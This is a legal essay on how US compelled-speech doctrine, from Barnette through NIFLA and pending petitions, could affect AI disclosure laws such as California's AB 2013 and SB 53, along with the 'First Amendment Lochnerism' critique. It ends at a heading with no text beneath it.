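# Does the growth of compelled-speech doctrine threaten disclosure-based regulation of AI?

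## Disclosure rules for AI and the three tests for compelled speech

Disclosure-based regulation requires a company to publish or report information without directly limiting what it may build or sell. It is one of the most common kinds of regulation in the United States. Food packages list ingredients, restaurants display their latest inspection grade, employers post notices about labor rights, and listed companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. US law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, also relies mostly on disclosure. Developers are largely free to choose what they train and release, but they must report information about it to the public or an agency.

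Disclosure rules for AI are open to challenge under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The amendment bars government from abridging the freedom of speech, and courts read it as protecting a right to stay silent too. When a law makes a company publish something, the company can argue that the government is violating this right by requiring it to speak, which lawyers call compelled speech. Judges usually decide such claims under one of three tests, which differ so much in strictness that the choice of test often settles the case.

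AI disclosure duties come in four main kinds. A training data summary describes the material a model learned from; California's AB 2013 requires developers to post the general sources of their data. A safety framework is a frontier developer's published account of how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models, and California's SB 53 requires one. A model report covers one system and might list the dangers the developer tested for before release and what it did about them. An incident report notifies a government office that something has gone wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. More such laws are on the way, and *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) cites New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, and a bill in Congress that would have the Federal Trade Commission write national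 rules on training data.

### Why a duty to publish counts as compelled speech

The doctrine grew out of a 1942 order by West Virginia's Board of Education that public school pupils salute the flag and recite the pledge of allegiance. Jehovah's Witnesses refused because they regarded the flag as a forbidden image. Schools expelled their children, the state treated the expelled children as unlawfully absent, and their parents faced fines and up to thirty days in jail. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the requirement in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that if the Bill of Rights protects a person's right to speak his mind, officials cannot be free to make him "utter what is not in his mind". He wrote that no official may prescribe what is orthodox in politics, religion or other matters of opinion.

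Wooley v. Maynard (1977) extended the principle from schools to license plates. New Hampshire stamped its motto, "Live Free or Die", on license plates and made it a crime to cover the words. George Maynard, another Jehovah's Witness, taped over them and served 15 days in jail. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state had turned his car into a "mobile billboard" for its own ideological message. New Hampshire claimed that the motto helped police recognize passenger plates, but the letters and numbers already did that. The state also wanted to promote state pride, but the Court answered that a wish to spread an ideology cannot outweigh a person's right not to carry it. Justice William Rehnquist argued in dissent that drivers do not affirm the motto by using a state-issued plate, just as an atheist does not affirm "In God We Trust" by spending a coin. The same doubt applies to business disclosures,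 since few people who read a mandatory label think it states the manufacturer's beliefs.

Barnette and Maynard objected to professing a belief. A company that must publish the size of a dataset has to state a fact about its own business, but courts treat that as compelled speech too. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, writes on his blog at Reason that the Supreme Court extended the doctrine to statements of fact in Riley v. National Federation of the Blind (1988), which concerned a law requiring professional fundraisers to disclose certain facts to donors before asking for money. *The Law of Compelled Speech* (Volokh, 2018) traces the idea back further, to the first state statute that any court struck down on free speech grounds. That statute required employers to give dismissed workers a letter explaining why they were dismissed, and Georgia's highest court rejected it in 1894.

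Even so, the law does not give a company's silence the same weight as a schoolchild's conscience. In *Compelled Speech and the Regulatory State*, Chen (2022) distinguishes several kinds of case that courts group together: those involving ideological statements, the exposure of private associations (such as Alabama's demand for the NAACP's membership list), duties to give other speakers access to one's property, and the disclosure of true facts by businesses and professionals. AI disclosure duties belong mainly in the last group, although a duty to assess risk fits there less comfortably than a duty to report a number. Chen attributes much of the difficulty to extending the law of Barnette and Wooley to situations that share only some of those cases' features.

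### What the government must show

Strict scrutiny is the default for any law that dictates what a speaker says, because such a law regulates speech by its content. To pass, the government must show that:

- it has a compelling interest, and
- the law is narrowly tailored to that interest, which in practice means that no less restrictive measure would do.

Few laws survive strict scrutiny, because even a law with a respectable purpose fails if the state could achieve that purpose without compelling anyone's speech. New Hampshire's license plate rule failed for this reason, although the state defended it as a way to help the police.

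Commercial speech gets less protection, and laws that regulate it usually face intermediate scrutiny. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). During the fuel shortage of 1973 New York had forbidden electric utilities to advertise in ways that promoted the use of electricity, and it kept the ban after the shortage eased. The Court agreed that saving energy was a substantial interest and struck the ban down all the same. It gave two reasons for allowing government more room over commercial speech than over other speech. Sellers know their products and markets, so they can judge whether their own messages are accurate, and the profit motive makes advertising hard to scare off. If the speech concerns lawful activity and does not mislead, the government must show that:

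- its interest is substantial,
- the regulation directly advances that interest, and
- the regulation is no more extensive than necessary.

Zauderer review is the lenient test, and the facts behind it were modest. Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio, advertised in 36 newspapers for women whom a contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield, had injured. Clients who lost would owe no legal fees, the advertisement promised. It did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio reprimanded him for that omission, and also for printing a drawing of the device and for offering legal advice. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), the justices threw out the reprimand for the drawing and the advice, which amounted to bans on truthful speech. They upheld it for the omission. The law protects commercial speech mainly because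 consumers gain from the information, Justice Byron White wrote, so an advertiser's interest in withholding a fact is "minimal". Courts today ask the government to show that a required disclosure is:

- purely factual,
- uncontroversial,
- reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and
- neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court used the words "purely factual and uncontroversial" only to describe what Ohio wanted Zauderer to print. Courts now treat them as conditions for applying the *Zauderer* test, mainly because of *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices in crisis pregnancy centers. Many disclosures don't meet these conditions. In *First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap*, Branum (2025) suggests that a chatbot's disclaimer that its answers come from AI and may contain errors would qualify. She doubts that a rule requiring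 developers to warn in their terms of service that AI may pose existential risks to humanity would also qualify.

When a disclosure qualifies, the government has little to prove. White refused to strike down a disclosure rule just because another way to reach the same end was conceivable, and he did not require Ohio to survey the public before concluding that people confuse "fees" with "costs". Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought this standard too lenient. He agreed that many disclosure rules are lawful but wanted the state to prove, as in Central Hudson, that a rule directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. Some judges today have in effect returned to his position.

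### The two questions that choose the test

*Is the required statement commercial speech?* If it is not, strict scrutiny normally applies. The Central Hudson opinion describes commercial speech both as speech that proposes a commercial transaction, such as an advertisement, and as expression "related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience". A safety framework on a developer's website fits neither description neatly, because it proposes no sale and its readers include journalists, researchers and officials as well as customers. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts often look at whether the speech promotes a product or has an economic motive, but disagree about how far the category extends beyond advertising and sales.

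The subject of a disclosure can also take it out of the commercial category. Branum calls disclosure duties tied to a company's editorial choices "speech about speech." Her AI example is a rule requiring a developer to disclose how it trains a model not to produce hate speech or political misinformation. She expects courts to apply heightened scrutiny to such a rule, perhaps strict scrutiny. Her argument depends on judges seeing the work of shaping a model's output as similar to editing a newspaper. If they see it as product engineering, the case for strict scrutiny is much weaker.

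Courts disagree about whether Zauderer covers compelled commercial speech that does not correct deceptive advertising. White's statement of the rule referred only to the state's interest in preventing deception. Many courts read the decision more broadly, so that Zauderer governs compelled commercial speech for any legitimate state purpose and Central Hudson governs restrictions on commercial speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold list warnings about cigarettes, sugar and cell phone radiation among the rules that courts have reviewed this way, along with country-of-origin labels on meat. Other courts treat Zauderer as an exception to Central Hudson, so a disclosure that falls outside the exception can still survive under Central Hudson's stricter test. A minority of judges, and many of the businesses that sue, would confine Zauderer to disclosures that correct misleading commercial speech. That reading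 would make AI disclosure laws harder to defend, because states that require disclosure of a model's training data are seldom trying to correct misleading advertising.

A judge may also bypass all three tests by treating a disclosure as part of the regulation of conduct and asking only whether it is a rational way to address the problem. Branum's example is a developer that must document its compliance with a rule that data centers draw half their power from renewable sources. A Congressional Research Service report, *Assessing Commercial Disclosure*, cautions that the Supreme Court has not often used this reasoning to uphold laws. This approach also helps most where the disclosure supports another rule, which a law that only requires publication may lack.

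### One duty under three tests

A convenient test case is AB 2013's requirement that developers disclose roughly how much data they trained on. They may give the figure as a range.

Under Zauderer review the state should win, because the figure is factual and politically uncontroversial, and posting a range is a small burden. The state can also plausibly argue that the figure helps buyers compare models. If a judge confines Zauderer to preventing deception, however, the state would have to argue that buyers are misled unless they know the size of the dataset, which is hard to show when the seller has made no claim about it.

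A rule requiring developers to disclose the size of their training datasets as a range could survive or fail under Central Hudson. Informing buyers is probably a substantial interest, but the state must show that dataset size informs them. A developer would reply that a smaller, cleaner dataset can produce the better model, and that a range vague enough to protect trade secrets gives buyers almost no information. The state would then want evidence that customers or researchers use such figures. The range helps the state on the last element, that the rule be no more extensive than necessary, because the company discloses less than it would with an exact count.

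The duty very likely fails strict scrutiny. Courts do not consider helping consumers compare products a compelling interest. Preventing a catastrophe would be one, but the state would then have to explain why it required public disclosure of dataset size, a crude proxy for danger, when it could test the model itself or ask for the number in confidence.

### What an early ruling decides

The kind of evidence Central Hudson requires takes time to gather, and companies often request a preliminary injunction before anyone has gathered it. This court order blocks a law while the case proceeds. A judge grants it partly based on a prediction that the challenger will win, and that prediction can be wrong. Neither granting nor refusing the injunction settles whether the law is valid; a refusal means that the challenger has not yet shown enough.

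In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), a group of drivers won a preliminary injunction before their case became moot. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they had not "prevailed" for the purpose of recovering attorney's fees, because no court had conclusively resolved their claims. Early rulings can still influence other cases, particularly when an appeals court explains which test applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote in June 2026 that the appeal over AB 2013, which arose after a court refused an injunction, could shape how judges treat other AI transparency laws.

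### Lochner v. New York

American lawyers have long disagreed about how closely judges should examine economic regulation, and *Lochner v. New York* has come to stand for that dispute. New York's Bakeshop Act of 1895 limited bakers to ten hours a day and sixty a week. Joseph Lochner, who owned a bakery in Utica, let an employee work longer, and the state fined him $50. In 1905 the Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to four. Justice Rufus Peckham held that the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take liberty without due process of law, protects a liberty of contract between employer and worker, and that the state had no good health reason to override it. He found the link between a baker's hours and the quality of the bread "too shadowy and thin". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected in dissent that the majority had decided the case on an economic theory that much of the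 country did not share.

The Court abandoned the doctrine in 1937, when it upheld a state minimum wage. By then critics had complained that the Constitution never mentions liberty of contract and that judges had used it to replace a legislature's view of working conditions with their own. The conservative jurist Robert Bork later called *Lochner* the "quintessence" of judicial usurpation. Teaching American History's *Lochner v. New York* quotes him and also presents the libertarian defense that large bakeries' workers had backed the hours limit to undercut small immigrant-owned competitors. The era's reputation is somewhat worse than its record. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lochner v. New York (1905)* notes that the justices upheld about as many regulations as they overturned. Lawyers still mostly use the name as an insult, and critics of the newer business speech cases apply it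 to judges who, they say, use the First Amendment as Peckham used liberty of contract.

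## How the Supreme Court widened protection for business speech after 2011

Lawyers who compare the newer business speech cases to Lochner usually start with 2011. Over the next twelve years, the Supreme Court repeatedly ruled for businesses, employees and nonprofits that objected to regulation on free speech grounds. The Court did three different things in these cases, though people tend to cite them as one long expansion. It treated more activity as speech. It classified more laws as content-based, which makes strict scrutiny the starting point. It also made Zauderer review, the lenient test for required factual disclosures, harder to obtain.

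Treating more activity as speech changes coverage, the lawyers' term for whether the First Amendment applies to an act at all. The other changes affect protection, meaning whether a covered act is shielded from regulation under the relevant test. The First Amendment already covered duties to publish a statement before 2011, so the changes in protection threaten disclosure rules far more.

### More activity counts as speech

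Pharmacies keep records of which drugs each doctor prescribes. Data companies bought those records without the patients' names and sold reports on them to drug makers, whose sales staff used the reports to tailor pitches to individual doctors. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug makers from using them in marketing, unless the doctor agreed. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Court struck down the law 6–3.

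Vermont argued that its law regulated commerce and affected speech only incidentally. The Congressional Research Service (2011) contrasts Sorrell with a 2008 case in which a similar argument won. In that case, the federal appeals court in Boston treated the sale of prescription data as conduct and compared the data to beef jerky. Justice Anthony Kennedy answered Vermont that the "creation and dissemination of information are speech", which the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Sorrell v. IMS Health* quotes as the heart of the case. He saw a strong argument that prescription data is speech, but he ruled against Vermont because it had singled out one use of the data, marketing, and one group of speakers, drug makers. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that this also undercut the state's privacy argument, since a law that blocks a single use of the records does little to keep them confidential.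 Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, saw the law as an ordinary rule about commerce and made the Lochner comparison himself.

Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman (2017) concerned how shops state their prices. Merchants pay a fee when a customer uses a credit card, and a New York salon wanted to pass the fee on openly by posting a cash price plus a surcharge for cards. State law forbade surcharges but allowed discounts for cash, even though both can result in the same prices. An appeals court had held that the law regulated prices, and therefore conduct rather than speech. All eight sitting justices voted to set that ruling aside. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for five of them that the law did not limit what merchants could charge, only how they could describe their prices. Without striking down the law, the Court told the appeals court to review it as a speech regulation and to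 consider whether it might survive as a disclosure rule under Zauderer.

Lorie Smith, a Colorado web designer, wanted to sell wedding websites but not to make them for same-sex weddings, which Colorado's anti-discrimination law did not allow. In 303 Creative v. Elenis (2023), the Court ruled for Smith by six votes to three, holding that the state could not force her to create a message she rejected. Justice Neil Gorsuch relied on Barnette and gave her work full protection even though she was selling it. Colorado had made this easier by agreeing in the lower courts that her sites would be original and expressive, a concession a state might not make in a case about a caterer.

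Lawyers usually group Janus v. AFSCME (2018) with these cases, although it involved no business. Mark Janus, an Illinois state employee, objected to paying about $45 a month to a union he had not joined. The Court had allowed such fees since 1977 if they funded collective bargaining and similar work but not politics. It overruled that precedent by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that bargaining with a government over pay is itself political, so the state cannot make an employee fund it without consent. Courts already treated forced payments for someone else's speech as a First Amendment problem, so the decision barely expanded what the amendment covers. Janus matters more for the Court's willingness to overrule precedent and for Alito's view that forcing people to speak does damage that silencing them does not. Having to fund a union's message is still quite different from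 having to describe one's own product.

The growth in First Amendment coverage mostly affects laws that legislatures wrote as rules of conduct. If a state lost its disclosure rules, some of the laws it adopted to replace them might therefore count as regulating speech too.

### More laws count as content-based

In Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015), all nine justices voted against an Arizona town that restricted a small church's signs. The church had no building of its own and put up signs each weekend to tell people where it was meeting. The town's code allowed political signs of up to 32 square feet and ideological signs of up to 20, but it limited signs giving directions to an event to six square feet and allowed them to go up no more than twelve hours beforehand.

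Six justices joined a much broader opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas. He wrote that a law is content-based if on its face it treats speech differently because of its topic or message, and that such a law faces strict scrutiny even if the legislature did not mean to censor anyone. Justice Elena Kagan thought Gilbert's rules were silly enough to fail any test, so she saw no need for the broad rule. Breyer worried that the rule would apply to many other laws, because governments routinely regulate speech by topic. His examples included securities filings, drug labels and a New York law that makes petting zoos post signs advising visitors to wash their hands.

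Reed dealt with limits on speech, and the Court applied its rule to compelled speech in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (NIFLA, 2018). The case concerned a California law on crisis pregnancy centers, which try to dissuade women from having abortions. Licensed clinics had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion, and give a number to call. Unlicensed centers had to disclose on site and in every advertisement that they had neither a license nor a licensed medical provider. The Court held, five to four, that both notices were likely unconstitutional. Justice Thomas combined Reed with Riley, the 1988 case on professional fundraisers, and reasoned that a law making people deliver a particular message changes the content of their speech and is therefore content-based.

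Breyer pointed out in dissent that "virtually every disclosure law" fits this description, because each one requires some particular message. He appears to have been right. The majority's reasoning makes strict scrutiny the default even when a law requires businesses to disclose facts, although courts had usually applied Zauderer directly to such laws, as Sokhansanj and Arnold recall.

It is less clear whether the reasoning suits every disclosure. Volokh, writing at Reason, observes that a fundraiser who must add a fact to a pitch gives a different pitch, whereas the pledge in Barnette and the motto in Wooley did not directly alter anything else the child or driver was saying. Those two cases rested on freedom of mind. A company that must post a separate report on its website looks more like the driver than the fundraiser, but a company's freedom of mind is an odd idea. Neither rationale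 fits such a report well, but the NIFLA majority did not draw this distinction.

### NIFLA's limits on Zauderer review

Among the major cases since 2011, only NIFLA narrowed Zauderer review. Thomas gave two reasons why the notice for licensed clinics did not qualify: it described the state's services rather than the clinic's own, and it mentioned abortion, which he called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The majority did not say that the notice was inaccurate, and it treated the subject as controversial even if the facts were not. The opinion leaves open how controversial a subject must be and whether a dispute among scientists is enough, and lower courts have since disagreed about both.

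For the unlicensed centers, Thomas assumed that Zauderer applied and still ruled against the notice. He required the state to prove that the notice addressed a harm that was "potentially real not purely hypothetical" and went no further than reasonably necessary. California offered no evidence that women mistook the centers for licensed clinics, and its lawyer had denied at oral argument that such confusion was the reason for the law. The notice was also a heavy burden, because a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to surround those two words with a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

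NIFLA puts the burden of proof on the state, a real change from Zauderer in 1985, when Justice White upheld Ohio's rule without asking the state for a survey. Justice Brennan had wanted much of this in Zauderer. NIFLA was at the preliminary injunction stage, and in a footnote the Court left open the possibility that California might still gather enough evidence later.

Thomas tried to reassure people who feared for existing rules, writing that the Court did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible" or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Breyer replied that the majority had not explained where the line fell. California had justified its law partly on health grounds, so he could not see why it fell outside the health category. He also pointed to an earlier case in which the Court had let Pennsylvania require doctors to give patients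 certain information before an abortion. If a state can make a doctor mention adoption, he asked, why can it not make a pregnancy center mention abortion? Thomas answered that Pennsylvania's rule was part of getting consent to a medical procedure, while California's notice went to every client whether or not a procedure took place. That answer distinguishes the Pennsylvania case reasonably well but leaves unclear which health warnings are safe, and Breyer predicted that Thomas's assurance would invite lawsuits.

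The assurance also helps old rules more than new ones. Ingredient lists have been required for decades, but a warning about a product that did not exist ten years ago has no such history. The state would therefore have to show that the warning is factual and uncontroversial, and the company will contest that.

### Demands for donor records

The First Amendment still applies when a state requires disclosure only to itself and promises confidentiality. California required charities to give its attorney general the names and addresses of their largest donors, on a form they already sent to the IRS. The state promised to keep the forms private, but it had mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 of them on its website. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Court struck down the requirement 6–3 for every charity, not just the two that had sued. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a state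 must tailor such a demand narrowly to its purpose even when strict scrutiny does not apply. California was collecting sensitive records from tens of thousands of charities and had hardly ever used them to open an investigation.

The right in that case was freedom of association, which the Court has protected against forced disclosure since Alabama tried to get the NAACP's membership list. A company's test results don't reveal anyone's private allegiances, so the decision applies to ordinary business reports only indirectly. It is still a warning to agencies that collect information in bulk for convenience.

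On April 29, 2026, the Court decided another case about donor disclosure, ruling unanimously for First Choice Women's Resource Centers, an anti-abortion group in New Jersey. The state's attorney general had subpoenaed donors' names, phone numbers and employers. Religion Clause's *Pregnancy Resource Center Has Standing to Challenge Subpoena for Donor Records* (2026) explains that the state wanted to ask a sample of donors whether they had believed that the centers provided abortions. The Court held that the subpoena alone, before any court had enforced it, burdened the group's freedom of association enough to let it sue, according to Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), in *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*. It did not decide whether New Jersey may eventually have the records. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena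 Fight* overstates the holding by describing it as a finding of a likely First Amendment violation.

### Rulings that went the other way

Breyer's fear that Reed would invalidate ordinary rules has not come true so far. In City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising (2022), the Court refused to apply strict scrutiny to a city code that treated billboards differently if they advertised something located elsewhere. The challengers argued that the rule was content-based under Reed because an official has to read the sign to apply it. The majority rejected that interpretation of Reed as too extreme.

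Moody v. NetChoice (2024) bears more directly on disclosure. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms remove or demote posts, and both states also required the platforms to explain individual decisions to the users affected. The Court set aside two appeals court rulings, without dissent, because neither court had considered everything the laws covered. Writing for the majority, Kagan cited Zauderer and told the lower courts to ask whether the required disclosures unduly burden expression. The passage is short, and the lower courts still had to apply it. But it counts against confining Zauderer to misleading advertising, since the explanations had nothing to do with correcting advertisements. Thomas wrote separately that the Court should reconsider Zauderer. Business also gained from Moody, because the same majority treated the selection and ranking of posts in a feed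 as expression, much like a newspaper's editing.

In two 2025 decisions, the Supreme Court applied less strict tests than the challengers wanted. In one, TikTok v. Garland, it unanimously upheld a federal law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern about China collecting data on some 170 million American users was unrelated to the content of their videos.

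Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton is the more surprising of the two decisions. Texas required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. That rule plainly depends on content, and three dissenters wanted strict scrutiny. Thomas, who had written Reed, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. He reasoned that minors have no right to such material and that the burden on adults was incidental. Texas had also ordered the sites to display health warnings about pornography, but an appeals court had blocked that requirement and the Supreme Court did not review it. Neither decision dealt with compelled speech, so they are weak evidence about how the Court would treat a disclosure rule, but they make it hard to argue that the Court applies Reed mechanically.

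### Chiles v. Salazar and the petitions on Zauderer

Both sides can find support in the Court's latest major ruling on professional speech, *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado forbids licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only conversation, challenged the ban as it applied to her. Eight justices agreed that the ban discriminated by viewpoint, because she could affirm a young client's identity but could not help a client who wanted to change it. The lower courts had treated her therapy as conduct and asked only whether the law was rational. SCOTUSblog reports that the justices sent the case back for strict scrutiny and strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

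Gorsuch's opinion is fairly friendly to required disclosures. He wrote that courts generally use "less searching review" when a law makes speakers disclose only factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, and that such laws have a long history. He did not mention deception as a condition for this. Kagan and Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined him. His remark about disclosure was not necessary to the result, because Colorado was suppressing speech rather than requiring it, so a later majority could set the remark aside.

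Chiles is less helpful to a state defending a disclosure rule as part of regulating conduct. Gorsuch recognized two situations in which a law escapes strict scrutiny on that ground. The speech may be integral to unlawful conduct, or the law may restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops someone from burning a flag. A company that fails to make a required disclosure has usually done nothing else unlawful, and a law that dictates what a company must report deliberately regulates the message.

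Challengers have also asked the Court to settle how broadly Zauderer applies. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a business-friendly advocacy group, wants it limited to fighting fraud. The State of West Virginia (2026) asked the justices in February to take a case to clarify the standard, even though states usually defend disclosure laws.

The most important petition is PhRMA v. O'Day, filed by the drug industry's trade association. Oregon requires manufacturers that raise prices beyond certain thresholds to report why, including "a narrative description and explanation" of all major factors. The state posts the reports online and may publish trade secrets if it thinks the public interest requires it. Fines can reach $10,000 a day. A trial judge ruled for the companies because Oregon offered little more than speculation about the law's benefits. A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit,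 the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that ruling in August 2025.

PhRMA's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the panel invented a test under which a state can justify almost any report about a product by saying that it corrects an "information asymmetry". Every disclosure law does that, so the test would rule none of them out. This is a good point if PhRMA describes the ruling accurately. But the Ninth Circuit's own summary, reprinted in the appendix that PhRMA (2026) filed, describes a more modest ruling, in which the panel classified the reports as commercial speech and declined to choose between *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer*.

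The petition also quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who warned as an appeals judge that there would be "no end" to what states could make manufacturers disclose if consumer curiosity were reason enough. PhRMA may be reading too much into this warning. Kavanaugh wrote it in a case about country-of-origin labels on meat, and he voted to uphold the labels because of their long history.

Oregon waived its right to respond to the petition in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, but the Court asked it for a response anyway (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). On June 22, 2026, the justices invited the federal government to give its views. Morgan (2026), who works for the Washington Legal Foundation and hopes that Oregon loses, says in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that only about a dozen petitions a term get this treatment.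 Legal experts told Scherer (2026), in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, that the effects could extend well beyond drug companies. The invitation means that the Court is considering the case but has not agreed to hear it, and the petition appears to be still pending.

The justices do not accept every compelled speech case that conservatives bring them. On November 16, 2026, they declined to review a California rule requiring continuing education courses for doctors to discuss implicit bias. The Ninth Circuit had held that the courses are the state's own speech, which the First Amendment does not restrict. Thomas objected in *Khatibi v. Yip* (2026) that heavy regulation cannot turn a private teacher's words into the government's. Alito joined him and Gorsuch also wanted to hear the case, which left the doctors one vote short of the four needed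 for review.

In the Oregon case, *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed by Elon Musk's company xAI, argues that the First Amendment protects the company's silence about its training data, the "secret sauce" of its models. xAI asks the Court to apply strict scrutiny whenever a law makes a company speak outside its own advertising or sales, and to limit Zauderer to correcting misleading advertisements. If the Court agreed, neither of the easier tests would apply to most AI disclosure duties. But xAI accepts in a footnote that health and safety warnings may still qualify for Zauderer because of their history, so NIFLA's assurance would probably still hold if PhRMA won.

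## The charge of "First Amendment Lochnerism"

First Amendment Lochnerism is the charge that judges now use freedom of speech against economic regulation as judges before 1937 used liberty of contract. *The Search for an Egalitarian First Amendment* (Kessler and Pozen, 2018) describes a version of this charge in which courts in both periods used a select set of individual rights to protect the economically powerful and to resist laws meant to help people with less.

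The Lochner charge is about the power that free speech doctrine gives judges to second-guess economic policy, which they would have even if businesses lost most of their cases. People often confuse this charge with two weaker complaints. The first is that businesses win too many free speech cases, but they could win often under a sound doctrine if legislatures kept passing badly drafted laws. The second is that the Court got a particular case wrong. A lawyer can think that NIFLA misread Zauderer without seeing any return to Lochner. Graber finds that critics on the left mix these ideas, complaining both that billionaires and corporations get more valuable speech rights than ordinary citizens and that the law's reasoning resembles Justice Peckham's.

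Judges also invoke Lochner to criticize decisions that have nothing to do with business. Chief Justice Roberts spent much of his dissent in the 2015 same-sex marriage case comparing the majority's approach to Lochner. Used this way, "Lochner" means little more than that judges have imposed their own preferences.

### Where the charge came from

The comparison is older than the commercial speech doctrine. In the 1940s, the Court's more liberal justices struck down local peddling taxes that burdened Jehovah's Witnesses who sold religious literature. Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote Barnette, dissented. Kessler (2016) recounts his warning that the majority was repeating the mistakes of liberty of contract and undermining democratic regulation of the economy.

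The Court held in 1942 that the First Amendment did not protect commercial advertising. It reversed that position in 1976, when it struck down Virginia's ban on advertising the prices of prescription drugs. In 1979, the law professors Thomas Jackson and John Jeffries published *Commercial Speech: Economic Due Process and the First Amendment*. Their title refers to the Lochner doctrine, also called economic due process, which they accused the Court of reviving. They argued that advertising serves neither self-government nor personal expression, the values they thought the amendment protects. Protecting it therefore amounted to protecting economic liberty, which the Court had left to legislatures since the New Deal.

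Justice William Rehnquist made the comparison in 1980 as the only dissenter in Central Hudson. He accused the majority of returning to the era of Lochner, when justices struck down state economic regulation based on their own ideas about how best to achieve a state's goals. Rehnquist was a conservative, and the Court's liberals had been the main supporters of protection for advertising. Conservative and liberal justices have since largely switched positions on the issue.

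Breyer revived the charge in his 2011 Sorrell dissent. He feared that the majority was bringing back Lochner's threat that judges would substitute their own decisions for democratic ones about ordinary economic regulation. In her 2018 Janus dissent, Kagan accused the majority of "weaponizing the First Amendment" in a way that lets judges intervene in economic and regulatory policy. She wrote that almost all such policy touches speech, because speech is part of every human activity.

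Amanda Shanor (2016), in *The New Lochner*, attributes the conflict partly to a business-led movement that brings free speech claims and partly to a change in how governments regulate. Agencies have moved from bans and mandates toward lighter tools, of which disclosure is one of the most common. A disclosure rule looks much more like speech regulation than a limit on emissions does, so the lighter tool is easier to challenge. Kessler and Pozen add that more of the economy now consists of collecting and selling information, which makes commerce look like speech. *The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) extends the complaint to claims that the Constitution protects automated information produced by cryptocurrencies, robocalls and social media bots.

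### The argument and its premises

Shanor gives the fullest version of the argument, which comes down to four steps:

1. Nearly all regulation touches speech.
2. If courts apply heightened review whenever regulation touches speech, they move economic policy from legislatures to judges.
3. Moving economic policy to judges is what was wrong with Lochner.
4. Courts that expand heightened review in this way therefore repeat Lochner's error.

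Shanor supports the claim about speech with everyday examples. Buying a car involves talking to a dealer, hearing a price and signing a contract, and robbing a bank involves asking for the money. Securities filings consist of words, and fraud law punishes people for what they say. Some litigants have used the fact that so many activities involve speech to attack rules few people would consider speech regulation. A federal appeals court struck down Washington, D.C.'s licensing scheme for tour guides because guides talk for a living. In Ohio, a trial judge thought that gold dealers would probably defeat a licensing law because it applied only to businesses that held themselves out to the public as buyers, but an appeals court rejected that argument.

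The obvious objection is that a law can affect speech without raising a First Amendment question. A doctor sued for malpractice after wrongly advising a patient to have a leg cut off will not plead freedom of speech, although the advice was only speech. Shanor gives this example herself and accepts that courts have always left much speech outside the amendment's coverage. She replies that nobody has a good theory of where coverage ends and that the boundary moves. The Court excluded films in 1915, for example, and included them in 1952. Her reply is fair, but the objection matters less for disclosure laws, because a law that makes a company publish a report regulates words directly, and courts already apply the First Amendment to many such laws.

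### How much power moves to judges

Since the late 1930s, courts have generally upheld economic regulation if it has any rational basis, as *Business Licensing and Constitutional Liberty* explains. But businesses have asked courts to apply strict scrutiny to disclosure laws in general. When the cell phone industry challenged a notice that Berkeley, California, required from sellers, the trial judge told the industry's lawyer, Theodore Olson, that disclosure requirements could not all suddenly face strict scrutiny, and Olson answered that the *Reed* decision required it.

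Courts have mostly not gone that far. The Supreme Court's billboard ruling in City of Austin and Gorsuch's remark on disclosure in Chiles both suggest that the Court is not moving in that direction. Shanor herself thinks it "highly unlikely" that judges will accept full deregulation. She expects businesses to use the First Amendment against particularly controversial regulations instead.

That prediction is easier to believe than her warning that the doctrine, taken to its logical end, would make self-government impossible. It also describes a real transfer of power, since judges who can choose between a lenient and a strict test can choose which policies survive. But it means critics now have to show that courts are choosing badly in actual cases, not just that the reasoning could reach too far.

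### What was wrong with Lochner

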